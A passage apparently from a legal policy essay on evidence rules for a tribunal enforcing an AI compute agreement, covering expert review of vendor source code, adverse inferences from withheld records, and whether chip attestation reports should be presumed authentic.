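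Courts can let experts examine software that contains trade secrets. In *State v. Chun* (2008), the Supreme Court of New Jersey accepted a breath-testing device only after experts for both sides had examined its source code, and it ordered corrections to the program. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court let a murder defendant's expert inspect the source code of DNA analysis software under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and how they may use it. National Law Review's *AI Forensic Tools* (2026) predicts similar disputes over trade secrets if American courts adopt Rule 707, because a reliability hearing would probably require error rates and validation studies that vendors are reluctant to disclose.

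A protective order protects a vendor less well when the accused is a state. An expert who reads Nvidia's firmware for a foreign government may find a flaw and tell that government without ever mentioning it in court. No domestic judge could punish the government for using it. Experts appointed by the tribunal could examine the code instead, ideally on the vendor's premises, and answer written questions from both sides. This protects the vendor better, but the accused has to trust experts it didn't choose. Open designs such as Caliptra reduce the problem for the parts they cover, since anyone can already read them.

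The ICJ has been cautious about drawing conclusions when states keep evidence secret. In Corfu Channel, Britain refused to produce certain naval orders, citing secrecy, and the ICJ declined to infer anything from the refusal beyond what the events showed. In the Bosnia case, Serbia supplied minutes of defence meetings with passages blacked out. Bosnia asked the ICJ to request the full text, but the court did not do so.

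If the parties to an AI agreement want a refusal to produce records to count against a party, they should therefore include a rule saying so, just as the emissions rules assign unfavourable values to missing data. The rule would have to cover vendors too, since a tribunal usually can't compel a foreign company to produce its records. The parties could require vendors to deposit the source code and fault records with a neutral laboratory before their chips become eligible for monitoring. If a vendor later withheld the records, the tribunal could disregard any attestation that depended on them.

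### Whether to presume that attestations are reliable

An agreement could also require the tribunal to accept attestations as reliable unless somebody proves otherwise. One reason to do so is that if the inspectorate had to prove every report sound, a prover could delay a case for years by disputing 3.65 million signatures. The Ministry of Justice has a similar worry that having to prove every device works could slow criminal prosecutions in England.

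Supporters could add that the prover, unlike a subpostmaster, owns the machines, has engineers and can store its own logs, so it is usually well placed to explain a bad report. The eIDAS presumptions also show that a rule can be limited to facts that cryptography is good at establishing.

The volume of reports is a weaker reason to presume them true than it seems, since one American-style certificate can cover a year's reports without any such presumption. A presumption would also help the wrong party when the reports are valid. A prover that had extracted the seeds from its Milan processors could submit perfect forgeries, and the verifier would have to prove that they were forged. When a report is unfavourable to the prover, a vendor under pressure from the accuser's government may have caused the failure, and the prover may be unable to show this without the vendor's records.

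Courts also tend to infer more from a presumption than it covers. The Post Office needed courts to accept that Horizon added up correctly, and the courts went on to accept that people had stolen money. In a compliance case, a tribunal might similarly go from presuming that a report is authentic to believing that the data centre complied.

A narrow presumption would keep most of the savings. If the inspectorate had recorded the chip's key and obtained a prompt time-stamp, the tribunal would presume that the registered chip signed the report after the verifier's challenge and that nobody has altered it since. It would presume nothing about what the chip computed. A party could remove the presumption by raising a specific objection, such as a published flaw in that product or a broken seal. Similarly, the March amendment would have required the court to be satisfied of reliability once somebody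 raised a reasonable challenge.

If a server's Milan CPU and H100 GPU both sent valid, time-stamped reports in June 2025, the tribunal would have presumed both reports authentic until Shen and Qin published their attack. If the verifier now cites the attack, a prover that relies on the CPU's report has to support it with seals, entry logs or a rerun of the recorded work. The tribunal would still presume the GPU's report authentic, but that report doesn't show which program directed the GPU.
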